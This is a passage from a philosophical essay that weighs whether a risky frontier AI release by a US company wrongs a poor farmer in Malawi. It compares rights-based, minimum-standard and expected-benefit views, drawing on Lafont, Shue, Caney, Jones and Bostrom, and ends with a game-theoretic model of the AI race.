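The objection may fail even without a global association. If parents let their child go hungry, the child's need gives the neighbours a reason to call the authorities, even though the parents had the first duty to feed the child. Anyone who explains Norway's concern in the same way accepts that the farmer's needs matter to strangers. It is then hard to see why they should matter less to the strangers who are putting her in danger.

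In her lectures, Lafont argues that state-centred theories mistake a means for an end. Governments have been among the worst abusers of their own people, so limiting their power is a good way to protect human rights. But if another kind of organisation replaced states, people would still need protection from torture and slavery. The aim must therefore be to protect people everywhere, and rules about how states treat their residents are one way to do that.

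Lafont's main example is the collapse of rice farming in Haiti. As US president, Bill Clinton pushed for deep cuts in Haiti's tariffs on American rice. Haitian farmers could not compete, and the country lost much of its ability to feed itself. In 2010 Clinton told a Senate committee that the policy "may have been good for some of my farmers in Arkansas" but had been a mistake, and he accepted personal responsibility. Lafont points out that under the state-centred view it is hard to say what Clinton had done wrong. He had served the people he was accountable to and kept to world trade rules. His government had the power to protect Haitians, but on this view it had no duty to do so. Haiti's government had that duty but lacked the power, and it had not clearly failed, because refusing the cuts might have harmed its people even more.

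The farmer in Malawi is in much the same position, except that nobody asks Malawi's government to agree to the release, whereas Haiti's government had to agree to the tariff cuts.

Lafont's solution keeps much of the state-centred view. She thinks each state can keep the main responsibility for protecting its own people and providing for them. But the duty to respect human rights binds everyone, including companies and bodies such as the World Bank. They could meet this duty by assessing how their plans would affect human rights before carrying them out. In the AI case, the company would have to study the danger to Malawians and act on what it found.

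Beitz asks in his book why a practice meant to protect individuals should give the main responsibility to states, and Lafont says she could not find his answer. A plausible answer is that dividing responsibility among states makes it clear who must do what. If every government runs the schools and courts in its own territory, each child has an identifiable government to complain to. This is a good reason to make Malawi responsible for the farmer's schooling, which it can provide, but a poor reason to make it mainly responsible for a danger that only the United States can stop.

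### Can a practice's purpose override its rules?

Sanchez Ainsa accepts for the sake of argument that human rights come from a global legal order and not from human nature. He argues that the order's own purpose still requires states to answer for dangers they control. Anything with a purpose can be judged by how well it serves that purpose. A blunt knife is a bad knife because knives are for cutting, and a doctor who chooses treatments for profit practises medicine badly. Human rights practice also has a purpose, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 describes as securing universal respect for the rights it lists.

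He then returns to the example of factory smoke that drifts over a border and makes a woman in the neighbouring state ill. Her own government has done all it can, so she has no complaint against it. If the polluting state has human rights duties only to people under its control, she has no human rights complaint against that state either. Human rights practice then fails by its own standard, because it leaves her unprotected from a danger that people cause and could stop. The remedy is to make the polluting state answerable to her.

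The weak point is the step from protecting everyone to this particular remedy. A country that wants to protect every house from fire can still give each town its own fire brigade. But suppose a workshop in one town keeps setting fire to houses in the next, and the second town's brigade is not allowed to enter the workshop. Anyone who cared about the houses would then want to change the rule. The aim of protecting everyone does not require one particular arrangement, but it is a reason against any arrangement that leaves some people with no protection.

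Even if the purpose of human rights shows that the United States ought to be answerable to the farmer, it does not show that the United States already is, because a bad rule can still be in force. States signed treaties with jurisdiction clauses, and they probably had other aims too, such as keeping foreign judges out of their politics. The philosopher James Nickel lists 14 functions that human rights have in current practice, so it is risky to pick one and let it override the rest. Sanchez Ainsa can accept much of this, since he is asking European states and courts to change their approach.

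Arguments from the purpose of human rights law have more force where the rules are unsettled. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepts that control over the source of a harm is enough for a state to owe human rights duties to people abroad, while the European Court of Human Rights does not. A judge who has to choose between these readings can reasonably consider which one better serves the aims of human rights law. Lafont also makes a good case against treating the present division of duties as part of what human rights are. She says that doing so gives "undue authority to the status quo".

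Established rules still deserve some weight because governments and courts rely on them. Besson fears that the wider rule would make human rights law less able to protect people. That could happen if states left treaties that made them answerable to the whole world, or if courts took on more cases than they could enforce. The institutions that have adopted the wider rule will provide some evidence about whether this prediction is correct.

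### Being safe and having a right to safety

Besson could say that her alternative can protect the farmer just as well. If the United States takes its duty to prevent cross-border harm seriously and makes the company test the system, fix its faults and delay the release, the farmer is as safe as she would be if the United States owed her a human rights duty.

Sanchez Ainsa replies that the farmer would be safe without having safety as a right. A kind dictator might keep all his subjects healthy, but they would have no way to hold him to account if he stopped. Following Henry Shue, Sanchez Ainsa thinks that a person enjoys a right only if institutions allow her to demand what it protects. Under Besson's alternative, the farmer would have to hope that the United States did its duty, or that Malawi complained on her behalf.

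A claim of her own could make a large practical difference, because it would not depend on her government's priorities. Malawi might drop its complaint in return for aid or cheap access to the system, or it might win compensation and spend the money on something else.

A claim would help the farmer against extinction, however, only if she could use it to stop or delay the release. If lawyers agreed that she was within US jurisdiction, her legal argument would be stronger, but that would not be enough by Sanchez Ainsa's own standard, because no international human rights court has the power to hear a case against the United States. If she had to choose between strict regulation and a right, and could enforce neither, she would have good reason to choose the regulation.

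Besson's alternative also might not cover AI. Its application to climate change has strong support. *Caution and Silence* (Jamali 2026) notes that the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2025 that states must prevent climate harm, even though it did not decide whether their human rights duties extend abroad. Its application to new technologies is more contested. Besson reports that the United States denies that the duty of care applies to cybersecurity without a specific rule or treaty. She thinks this is a mistake, but the US government could make the same argument about frontier AI. The farmer would then have no human rights claim because the United States does not control her, and no protection from the law on cross-border harm because no AI treaty provides it.

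## The view that everyone is owed a minimum standard of life

Humanists and defenders of the practical conception disagree mostly about which government has to protect the farmer. Other philosophers focus on how much protection a person must have. They think there is a minimum level of security and subsistence below which nobody may push another person. On stronger versions of this view, it is also wrong to leave people below the minimum when others could easily lift them above it. Humanists and their opponents can both accept such a minimum, because it concerns what human rights protect and leaves open where those rights come from.

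### Shue's argument for subsistence

The American philosopher Henry Shue gave the idea its best-known defence. In *Basic Rights*, he argues that people should honour the rights to security, subsistence and liberty first and sacrifice them last, because all other rights depend on them. Subsistence includes clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and a minimum of preventive health care, as Nickel reports in *Poverty and rights*.

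Hardly anyone denies that the farmer has a right to security, so most of the argument has been about subsistence. Tomalty, in *The Link between Subsistence and Human Rights*, sets out Shue's reasoning:

1. If everyone has a right to one thing, and nobody can enjoy it without enjoying a second thing, then everyone has a right to the second thing too.
2. Everyone has some human rights, such as the right not to be tortured.
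3. Nobody can enjoy any right without enjoying subsistence.
4. Everyone therefore has a human right to subsistence.

Here, a person "enjoys" a right only if society guarantees its object against standard threats, which Shue defines as "common, or ordinary, and serious but remediable". A man in a lawless town does not enjoy his right against assault, even if nobody has attacked him yet.

Shue's definition helps the farmer because it explains how a risk that never comes about could violate her rights, which humanists found hard to do. If her safety depends on luck, she can lack something she has a right to even in years when nothing goes wrong. But Shue asks only for reasonable guarantees against standard threats, and a one in ten thousand chance of an AI catastrophe may not be a standard threat, for the same reasons that made it a doubtful case for Beitz. Pneumonia and diarrhoea in small children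 clearly are standard threats, so the definition supports a sick child's claim in the farmer's village more firmly than the farmer's complaint about AI.

Critics have mostly attacked the third step. Shue defends it by arguing that hungry people are open to coercion. Somebody could offer them food in return for submitting to a limited amount of torture, so their right against torture is never secure. The critics reply that a government could outlaw such bargains. Elizabeth Ashford, another defender of subsistence rights, answers that a ban would leave the hungry person worse off, since she would agree to torture only if hunger were worse. Similarly, a ban on child labour can leave a family unable to buy food. To protect the child properly, the government also has to make sure that the family can eat.

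Onora O'Neill's objection is harder to answer. Everyone can refrain from taking the farmer's food, but nobody can feed all the hungry people in the world. Until some institution assigns the job of feeding the farmer, she cannot say who has wronged her by failing to do it. O'Neill concludes that a claim to provision held against everybody at once is not really a right. Tomalty agrees, and adds that the first step of Shue's argument assumes that a right always includes a claim to have others guarantee it, which O'Neill denies. Tomalty thinks Shue's argument still gives states good reason to create a legal human right to subsistence, because the law can specify who must provide what.

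O'Neill's objection does not apply to the farmer's complaint about the release, because the farmer knows which company is releasing the system and which government allowed it, and is asking them only to refrain. When a child has malaria, nobody is so obviously responsible. Even so, if children die because nobody has assigned the job of treating them, people who could help to assign it have a strong reason to do so.

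### Caney's three thresholds

The political theorist Simon Caney avoids O'Neill's objection by relying on less demanding rights. His *Climate Change, Human Rights, and Moral Thresholds* treats human rights as minimum thresholds that generally take priority over other values, such as efficiency or total happiness. He argues that climate change breaches three of them: the rights that others not arbitrarily take people's lives, not create serious threats to their health, and not deprive them of the means of subsistence. Others can respect each of these rights by leaving people alone. Christoph Herrler, in Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022), notes that Caney deliberately made these rights weaker than the ones in UN documents so that opponents would find less to dispute.

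The right to health may be the farmer's best argument. Caney defines the right to life as a right not to be killed, and the release will probably kill nobody. But the right to health forbids creating a serious threat to health, which a company can do without anyone falling ill. If the system could help someone design a pandemic virus, the company may have breached the farmer's right to health as soon as it released the system. That depends on whether a threat can count as serious when the harm is very unlikely.

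On Caney's view, people cannot justify pushing others below the minimum standard by pointing to the cost of avoiding it. A factory owner whose plant makes the neighbours ill cannot defend it by saying that closing it would be expensive, and slaveholders could not keep their slaves on the grounds that freeing them would ruin the plantation. Caney also rejects the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg's argument that warming will save more people from cold than it kills through heat. He thinks that even if Lomborg's numbers were right, emitters would be killing some people to save others.

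### Rawls's duty of assistance

Caney's three rights would not require anyone to treat a child who caught malaria from a mosquito. Rawls's theory does include a duty to help, but it is a duty between societies. In *The Law of Peoples*, he argues that well-ordered societies, roughly those with just or decent institutions, must assist "burdened" societies, which lack the political traditions, skills or resources to become well-ordered. They must keep helping until a burdened society can manage its own affairs, and may then stop even if it is still relatively poor.

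Rawls defends this cut-off with an example. Two countries start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves more, while the other prefers a quieter, pastoral life. Decades later the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax the first country to benefit the second, since each chose freely. By the same reasoning, if Malawi's institutions are already decent, Americans owe it no share of the wealth that AI brings them.

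The example is persuasive about countries that chose to be less rich, but less so about a country that cannot afford enough nurses despite having honest courts and a responsive government. Rawls might say that such a country is still burdened, because he counts subsistence as a human right and regards avoidable famine as a sign that a government does not care about human rights. But he treats political culture as most important and says that money alone will not cure injustice. In *Global justice without end?*, Tasioulas accepts that assistance should have a cut-off but finds Rawls's too undemanding. He would continue assistance until people have an adequate standard of living. On this view, the farmer's neighbours would be owed assistance if they cannot get basic treatment for their children.

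### A floor for AI made only of restraints

In AI, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) make the clearest proposal for a minimum standard that doesn't require anyone to provide goods or services. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* proposes that advanced civilian AI systems treat a short list of rights as limits on whatever else they do. The list would probably include life, security of the person, property and freedom from torture. An international convention would fix its contents, and a system's behaviour would comply if a designated court would judge that it did. Developers would train their systems to predict those judgments and discard any plan predicted to violate the listed rights.

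Bajgar and Horenovsky leave out duties to provide goods such as health care and pensions because it makes little sense to require every AI system to supply them. A chess program or a robot vacuum cleaner can reasonably have a duty not to injure anyone, but not a duty to provide health care. This is a good reason to leave such duties out of a rule for machines, but it does not show that the company or government behind a machine has no duty to provide anything.

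Their treatment of risk is less reassuring. They propose a heavy but finite penalty for violations, perhaps a large share of the owner's profits, which the system would include in its calculations. The penalty is finite because a system that had to avoid every possible violation, however unlikely, could hardly act. Suppose a company expects to make $10 billion from a system and would lose half of it after a violation. If the chance of a violation is one in ten thousand, the expected penalty is $500,000 ($5 billion × 0.0001), which would barely affect the decision. If the violation caused human extinction, nobody would be left to collect the penalty. Such penalties may work for property damage or ordinary injuries, but to prevent a catastrophe someone has to be able to stop the company beforehand.

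### What a floor forbids and what it permits

If everyone is owed a minimum standard of life, some arrangements that look fair are unacceptable because they leave people below it. In *Global environment and international inequality*, Shue imagines three people with yearly incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900, the poorest of whom needs $750 to survive. Each contributes a third of their income to a common project. The richest has $6,000 left and the next $2,000, but the poorest has only $600, which is too little to live on. Suppose that a new AI system disrupts trade and costs every household a third of its income. An engineer in California would have to cut back, while a poor farmer might go hungry. Someone who holds that everyone is owed a minimum would object to the system even if its total gains were much larger than its losses, as long as the gains went to people who already had far more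 than enough.

The same reasoning applies to the cost of precautions. Shue compares a poor country to a starving man whose neighbour asks him to stop looking for food and help mend a leaking roof. He thinks it unfair to ask a poor country for such help without guaranteeing that its people's essential needs will be met. If American companies make engineered pandemics more likely, and Malawi has to move money from its clinics to virus surveillance, Malawians are paying for a problem that other people created. On this view, the companies or the US government should pay for the surveillance.

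This view allows almost any inequality above the minimum. If the release made Californians ten times richer and left the farmer as she was, with enough to live on, this view alone would give her no grounds to complain about the gap. Shue himself thinks that some things, such as dignity and respect, must stay equal, but that requirement does not follow from the minimum.

It is also unclear how a minimum standard applies to risk. The farmer is above the minimum today, and the release gives her a small chance of falling below it. Caney opposes letting advantaged people expose vulnerable people to risks that threaten their basic interests, and he objects that cost-benefit analysis ignores whether the people in danger created the danger. His objection is strongest when rich people endanger poor people and escape the danger themselves, but in an extinction the company's engineers would die too.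 A rule against exposing people to risk also cannot cover every risk, so a minimum standard needs a threshold of probability before anyone can apply it.

### Weighing the risk against children's lives

Large numbers of small children die from preventable causes. About 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, according to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), and 58 per cent of those deaths were in sub-Saharan Africa. If current trends continue, another 27.3 million will die before 2030. Of these, 17.4 million would survive if every country had the average child mortality of high-income countries.

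Suppose the Californian system has a one in two chance of preventing a fifth of these deaths for five years, by speeding up diagnosis and the discovery of medicines. These odds are invented, as is the one in ten thousand chance that the system kills everyone. At the 2024 rate, success would save 980,000 children a year, or 4.9 million over the five years. The expected gain is therefore 2.45 million lives, while the expected loss from catastrophe is still 800,000.

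If a death the company causes counts the same as a death it fails to prevent, the release looks right, because on average it saves 2.45 million lives and causes 800,000 deaths. If causing a death is worse, the release looks wrong once a caused death counts for slightly more than three that the company fails to prevent. If not harming takes strict priority, the release would be wrong even if it were certain to save every child, provided that the risk is large enough to count as a harm.

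Few people will be happy with either extreme. Tomalty thinks it is surely worse to violate a right than to fail to prevent a violation, and most people agree that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save two others with his organs. But it is hard to tell parents whose child is dying of pneumonia that a one in ten thousand danger to others is decisive, whatever the benefit. Philips, in *Actualizing Human Rights*, would set priorities among human rights by considering how important the interests are, how many people are affected and how uncertain the effects are, with equal treatment as a constraint. This is more flexible than strict priority, although people could still disagree about how to weigh these factors.

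Counting both kinds of death alike can favour delay. Suppose a year of testing would cut the risk of everyone dying from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred thousand. That would avoid 720,000 expected deaths (8 billion × 0.00009), while delaying the medical benefits by a year would lead to 490,000. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should then want the delay. If testing only halved the risk, it would avoid 400,000 expected deaths, and the same person should oppose it. People who say that caution leads to more deaths are sometimes right, but they need to say how much the delay would reduce the risk.

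The minimum standard thus supports the competing claims of the farmer and the sick child. *Climate Change, Fundamental Interests, and Global Justice* quotes Caney's requirement that an interest be "fundamental enough to impose obligations on others". The farmer's and the child's interests are equally fundamental, since both concern staying alive, so this requirement gives no reason to prefer one claim unless the obligations differ. Caney would say they do, because the company would be endangering the farmer, whereas nobody caused the child's illness.

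Yet restraint alone can also help the child. Bajgar and Horenovsky point out that a right to health care has a negative side, which forbids others from interfering with a person's access to it. A government that seized a shipment of medicine bound for Malawi would be interfering. It is less clear that a government interferes when it stops a company from releasing an AI system that might one day discover a medicine, because nobody has the medicine yet. But as AI tools become part of ordinary clinics, withdrawing them will look more like seizing the shipment.

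The system may make some of the people it endangers safer overall. Suppose a newborn in the farmer's village has a 4 per cent chance of dying before the age of five. The system would lower that by 0.4 percentage points on average (4 × 0.2 × 0.5), which is forty times the danger it adds. This is closer to giving the baby a vaccine with a rare fatal side effect, which risks its life to improve its chance of living, than to breaking a man's arms and giving him a million dollars, which Caney says the money cannot justify. The farmer gets little of this protection because she is an adult, and a child in California gets little because rich countries have already prevented most such deaths. So even if the release is good for the baby, the company still has to justify the risk to everyone else.

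### Benefits that nobody has guaranteed

All of this assumes that the benefits will reach the children, and there are reasons to doubt it. Most of these deaths are already preventable with proven, low-cost interventions and good health care, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). A new medicine might also fail to reach the children who need it. UNICEF reports that countries the World Bank classes as fragile or affected by conflict have a quarter of the world's births and half of its under-five deaths. Better software will not end the wars or repair the roads in these countries. Although medical technology kept improving, the annual fall in under-five mortality slowed from 3.9 per cent between 2000 and 2015 to 1.5 per cent between 2015 and 2024.

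Poor countries are also short of data on where help is needed. Low-income countries had 31 per cent of under-five deaths in 2024 but supply only 14 per cent of the data points on child mortality since 1990, while high-income countries had 1 per cent of the deaths and supply 22 per cent of the data. An AI system that helped a health ministry decide where to send its nurses would have the least data to work with where the most children are dying.

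Stanford HAI found that a few countries have most advanced AI development and computing power, which suggests that most of the developers' profits will go to those countries. The finding is weaker evidence about who benefits from using AI, since a nurse in Malawi might gain a great deal from a model built in California. But a company that wants to count her patients as a reason for the release needs evidence that they will benefit, and by how much. If only a tenth of the expected gain arrives, the release saves 245,000 lives on average, well below the 800,000 it puts at risk. It would then be wrong even if harming people were no worse than failing to help them.

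Rich countries have made a similar argument about industrialisation, saying that poor countries also gained from the medicines and machines it made possible. Shue replies that poor countries mostly had to pay for these things, often by going into debt, so the benefits do not cancel the environmental damage. Shue is right about who owes what, because a shop that sells someone bread has not compensated him for driving into his car. But a mother who buys a malaria drug for two dollars gains far more than two dollars' worth. A tally of AI's good and bad effects should include that gain, as long as she can afford the drug.

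A guarantee would have to cover people who cannot afford it. Shue leaves open whether families, governments or international bodies should provide the minimum, as long as it "was in fact guaranteed" and there is a backup if one arrangement fails. Writing about clean energy, Caney asks policymakers, especially in rich countries, to provide incentives for developing new technologies and spreading them to people who need them. He also wants accountable institutions through which those affected can defend their rights. For AI, the company might have to pay into a fund before the release, and health ministries would decide how to spend the money. The US government would cover the payments if the company went bankrupt, and Malawi would need some way to sue if neither paid.

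A fund can guarantee bed nets, vaccines and nurses, which already exist, but not that an AI system will discover a cure. The company or the US government could pay for this existing aid without releasing anything, so the children's lives are a reason for the release only if the system can do something for them that money cannot. Even if the company could pay only out of the profits from the release, the United States could find the money elsewhere. Shue thinks it unfair not to guarantee everyone an adequate minimum in a world where some people have far more than enough and there is easily enough for everyone. If he is right, rich countries already owe poor children this help and cannot offer it in exchange for permission to endanger them.

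### Is a minimum too low?

A minimum standard may also miss much of what is wrong with imposing a catastrophic risk. If an AI system let a handful of people take permanent control of every government on earth, but they kept everyone fed, healthy and physically safe, none of Caney's three thresholds would be crossed. Most people would still call this a catastrophe. Shue can object because he counts some liberties as basic. Caney can object too, since he says there may be further human rights and other grounds for criticism. But each right added to the minimum makes it more demanding and gives opponents more to reject.

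Extinction raises a different problem, because a minimum standard of life covers the eight billion deaths but not the loss of all later generations. If everyone dies, nobody is left to fall below the standard. The philosopher Michael Sandel, whom Herrler quotes in Intergenerational Justice Review, wrote in 1986 that nuclear war would bring "a loss beyond the loss of lives", because a shared world would end too. Herrler thinks the language of human rights can still protect future generations, since people born later will need food, water and safe places to live, but his argument assumes that there will be such people.

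The minimum standard's low level is also its main attraction, because it makes agreement between governments easier. Bajgar and Horenovsky observe that practically every country protects life, physical integrity and property to some extent, and that governments can agree on these protections for different religious, ethical or political reasons. They think agreement should be even easier when the rights restrain AI systems, because authoritarian governments do not want dangerous machines in their streets either. Chinese and American officials, for example, are more likely to agree that AI must not kill people than that it must make the world more equal.

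Every government says it protects life, but governments may agree on less than it seems. Bajgar and Horenovsky themselves quote the political theorist Richard Bellamy, who says charters are abstract because that makes agreement easier, and leave disputes about substance for later. The farmer needs governments to agree that a one in ten thousand chance of killing everyone violates the right to life, and a shared belief in that right does not produce this agreement.

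The lowest minimum standard, which only forbids harm, also appeals more to some countries than to others. Rich states that intend to be careful would have to do little to comply. Poor states may have more urgent problems, and Shue expects them to answer a request for cooperation by asking for help with food, clean water and jobs. A treaty that included some of this help might therefore be easier for Malawi to accept, though harder for the United States.

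Rawls's view supports a further objection without adding to the list of rights. He holds that a fair principle between societies must be one that each could reasonably accept without becoming another's inferior or coming under its control. Malawi could accept a small shared danger on those terms if it had some say in the decision and other countries accepted similar dangers from it. In the example, Americans make the decision and Malawians learn of it only afterwards, if at all, which is a reason to object to the release even if the risk is too small to breach anyone's minimum.

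## The view that total expected benefit should decide

People who judge by total expected benefit think no right should settle the matter in advance. They would weight each possible outcome of the release by its probability and add up the effects on everyone, so it doesn't matter to them which government is answerable to the farmer.

A defender of this view would say that individual vetoes protect people badly. If anyone could veto any risk to her life, one person in eight billion could stop air travel or a vaccination programme. The farmer would probably lose more from other people's vetoes than she gained from her own. Vetoes also favour the status quo, in which many people die. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates that disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people a day.

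Suppose the farmer, the engineer and a child with malaria had to agree on a rule for such releases before learning which of them they would be. Each would have good reason to choose the rule that gave the best prospects to someone who could be any of the three, and that rule would often permit small risks.

Let p be the chance of catastrophe, B the total gain if all goes well and L the total loss if it does not. The release is better than doing nothing if (1 − p) × B > p × L. But B consists largely of wealth and L of lives, so someone has to put them in the same units.

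### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones offers a way to do this. In the simpler of two models in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, consumption per person grows at a rate g for as long as people use AI, and each year of use brings a chance δ that everyone dies. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth having as long as

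δ × v < g.

Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is roughly 6. Suppose that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and that the yearly danger is 1 per cent, a figure Jones describes as "completely made up". The expected loss is then 6 per cent and the gain is 10 per cent, so people should start using AI. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and v rises. They should stop when v reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

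How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists express with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, whether a person is rich or poor. v then reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold (e^4 ≈ 55), which takes 40 years. By then the chance that everyone has died is 33 per cent (1 − e^(−0.01 × 40)).

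If γ is 2, welfare cannot rise above a ceiling of 7 units, where death counts as 0. An average American today has 6 units. Doubling her consumption raises this to 6.5, and doubling it again raises it to 6.75. In this case, people should stop using AI after only four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If γ is 3, the acceptable risk is 2 per cent. But if the yearly danger is 2 per cent instead of 1, the expected loss at the start is 12 per cent, and people should not use AI at all for any of these values of γ.

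Jones's second model is closer to the Californian release because all the danger comes at once, when people adopt the technology. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting under different assumptions about what AI achieves.

| How fast extra consumption loses value (γ) | 10% yearly growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
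| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If welfare has an upper limit, even infinite wealth justifies only a modest risk, because it cannot raise anyone's welfare above that limit. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because halving mortality would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. So the case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on medical progress.

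The invented risk of one in ten thousand is far below every figure in the table, but Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar method and get much lower limits. With yearly growth of 30 per cent and a 3 per cent discount on future welfare, they would accept a 45 per cent chance of extinction if γ is 1, 0.28 per cent if it is 1.5, and about 0.001 per cent if it is 2. The risk from the release would be roughly nine times the last of these limits. The gap from Jones is so large because they measure consumption against bare subsistence. On that measure, if γ is 2, people today already have nearly all the welfare that consumption can provide, so they have almost nothing left to gain.

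Jones notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, since extra consumption would do more for them. Suppose the farmer consumes a fiftieth of what an average American does. If γ is 1, her v is only about 2 (6 − ln 50), so she should accept a yearly danger of 2 per cent that Americans should refuse, provided that her own consumption also grows by 10 per cent a year. If γ is 2, the formula gives an absurd result. It puts her welfare at −43 (7 − 50), which is worse than death, so killing her would count as a benefit. Jones fitted the formula to average Americans and doesn't apply it to Malawi. But anyone who wants to add up benefits and harms across the whole world needs another way to value poor people's lives. They cannot use what each person would pay for safety, since the farmer would then count for less than the engineer merely because she has less money.

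In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that somebody will build AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual output per person. Across ten million simulations, the best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of national income a year, even giving no weight to future generations. In a third of the simulations the best level is zero, mostly because the danger is tiny or money does little to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also conclude from standard cost-benefit analysis that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

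This view can therefore be demanding. By the same arithmetic, Americans should be willing to pay up to $340 billion to remove the one-in-ten-thousand risk ($10 million × 0.0001 × 340 million people). A $10 billion testing programme would be worth its cost if it removed even a tenth of the danger, without counting any benefit to the farmer.

### Bostrom's argument for people now alive

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning about human extinction, argues in a 2026 paper that people now alive may have good reason to accept a high risk from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares building it to dangerous surgery on a patient who will die without it, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette.

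He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below 97 per cent. If the medical advances from superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

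This compares launching now with never launching, but people can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the danger is 20 per cent today and falls by a fifth each year. Bostrom's formula for the undiscounted case gives an optimal wait of a little over three years, by which time the danger is about 10 per cent. After that, the expected loss from ordinary deaths during another year of waiting would be greater than the expected gain from added safety. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so he suggests building it quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment.

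This reasoning suggests that delaying the Californian release could lead to many deaths. The 800,000 expected deaths from catastrophe are fewer than the deaths from ordinary causes every five days. If the system were certain to end nearly all ordinary deaths, even a week's delay would lead to more expected deaths than the release. If it had only a one in a hundred chance of doing so, the company could delay for about 15 months before the expected deaths from delay matched those from the release.

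In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström sharply objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, leaves out future generations and ignores what people actually want. Leaving out future generations makes a large difference, because Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that if they count, a very long delay can be best as long as it makes extinction less likely. Two people who want to maximise expected benefit can therefore give opposite advice because they disagree about who "everyone" includes.

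Häggström expects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to a thousand, while the blogger Nicholas Decker expects people to accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Neither offers survey evidence for his view. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström considers this disclaimer too convenient, since Bostrom chose to publish this half of the calculation first.

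Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and describes extinction as a reshuffling of deaths that were going to happen anyway. But every murder victim was also going to die anyway. A thirty-year-old farmer who dies in a catastrophe loses decades of life. If that loss didn't matter much, neither would the extra decades that AI medicine could give people, and Decker's main reason for building AI would disappear.

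Decker also argues against rights theorists that risking someone's death cannot always be wrong, since drivers and people with flu endanger strangers every day. Once rights theorists start arguing about how much risk is acceptable, he says, they have accepted that consequences decide. That does not follow. A town setting a speed limit considers how badly a crash would hurt a pedestrian and how slowly traffic can reasonably move, but a driver still may not exceed the limit just because he would make a lot of money by arriving sooner.

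### Whether AI would remove other dangers

Much of the case for accepting the risk depends on the claim that the world is already dangerous and that AI would make it safer. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably pursues what people want, could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons.

Suppose, with invented figures, that other dangers have a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone each year, and that the Californian system would cut this chance by a tenth for ten years. It would then remove a total risk of about one in a thousand (0.001 × 0.1 × 10), ten times the risk it adds. The release would make the farmer safer. A rights theorist can take this argument seriously too, because nobody would be sacrificing the farmer for other people's benefit.

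However, it is uncertain whether the effect is positive or negative. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that "weak links", the tasks that machines cannot yet do, will delay AI's benefits but may make its dangers arrive sooner. A new medicine needs every step from the laboratory to the clinic to work, while an attacker may need to break only one part of a system. An AI that was superhuman only at programming could help someone hack into a virology laboratory long before it helped anyone cure a disease. Bostrom also thinks that if death rates change sharply when such systems first become possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall.

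The company would therefore have to show that this particular system reduces danger overall, and a promise about a later, wiser system would not be enough. It would also have to compare the release with safer ways of getting the same protection. If governments could prevent most pandemics with vaccines, better laboratory security and a narrower AI tool that designs drugs, only the additional protection from the release would count in its favor.

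### Whether a rival's plans can justify the release

Developers and governments often say that if they hold back, somebody worse will go ahead. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described two barely controlled races in June 2026, one among a few companies and one between two superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

If only expected outcomes matter, a rival's plans are relevant when the release would change them. Suppose a careless rival has an even chance of releasing a system three times as dangerous as the Californian company's. If the company's release made the rival give up, the expected danger to the farmer would fall from 1.5 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the rival carried on regardless, it would rise to 2.5 in 10,000. The company therefore needs evidence that its release would stop the rival. A successful product may well encourage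 competitors instead, because they could see what to copy and investors would be more willing to fund them.

The rival-builder argument justifies a release only when the release protects people from harm that a rival would otherwise have caused. A pharmacist cannot excuse selling poison to a murderer by pointing out that the shop next door would have sold it, but she does protect the victim if she sells the murderer a harmless powder so that he doesn't go next door.

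*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, models the incentives of two sides that could race to build AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, whether or not the other does, although both would prefer that neither built. In the essay's model, each side gets 0 if neither builds. If there is a race, the winner gains W and the loser loses W, unless the winner loses control of its AI. That happens with probability q, and each side then loses D. A side that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − q) × W − q × D. This is negative whenever q is greater than W / (W + D), and neither side then wants to build if it is sure that the other will not. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 10 per cent.

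Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other's commitment. The hard part is assuring each side that the other will stop. In such a race, fear of the rival explains why neither side stops, and it gives both a reason to accept inspections, but it does not justify building once inspections have shown that the other side has stopped.

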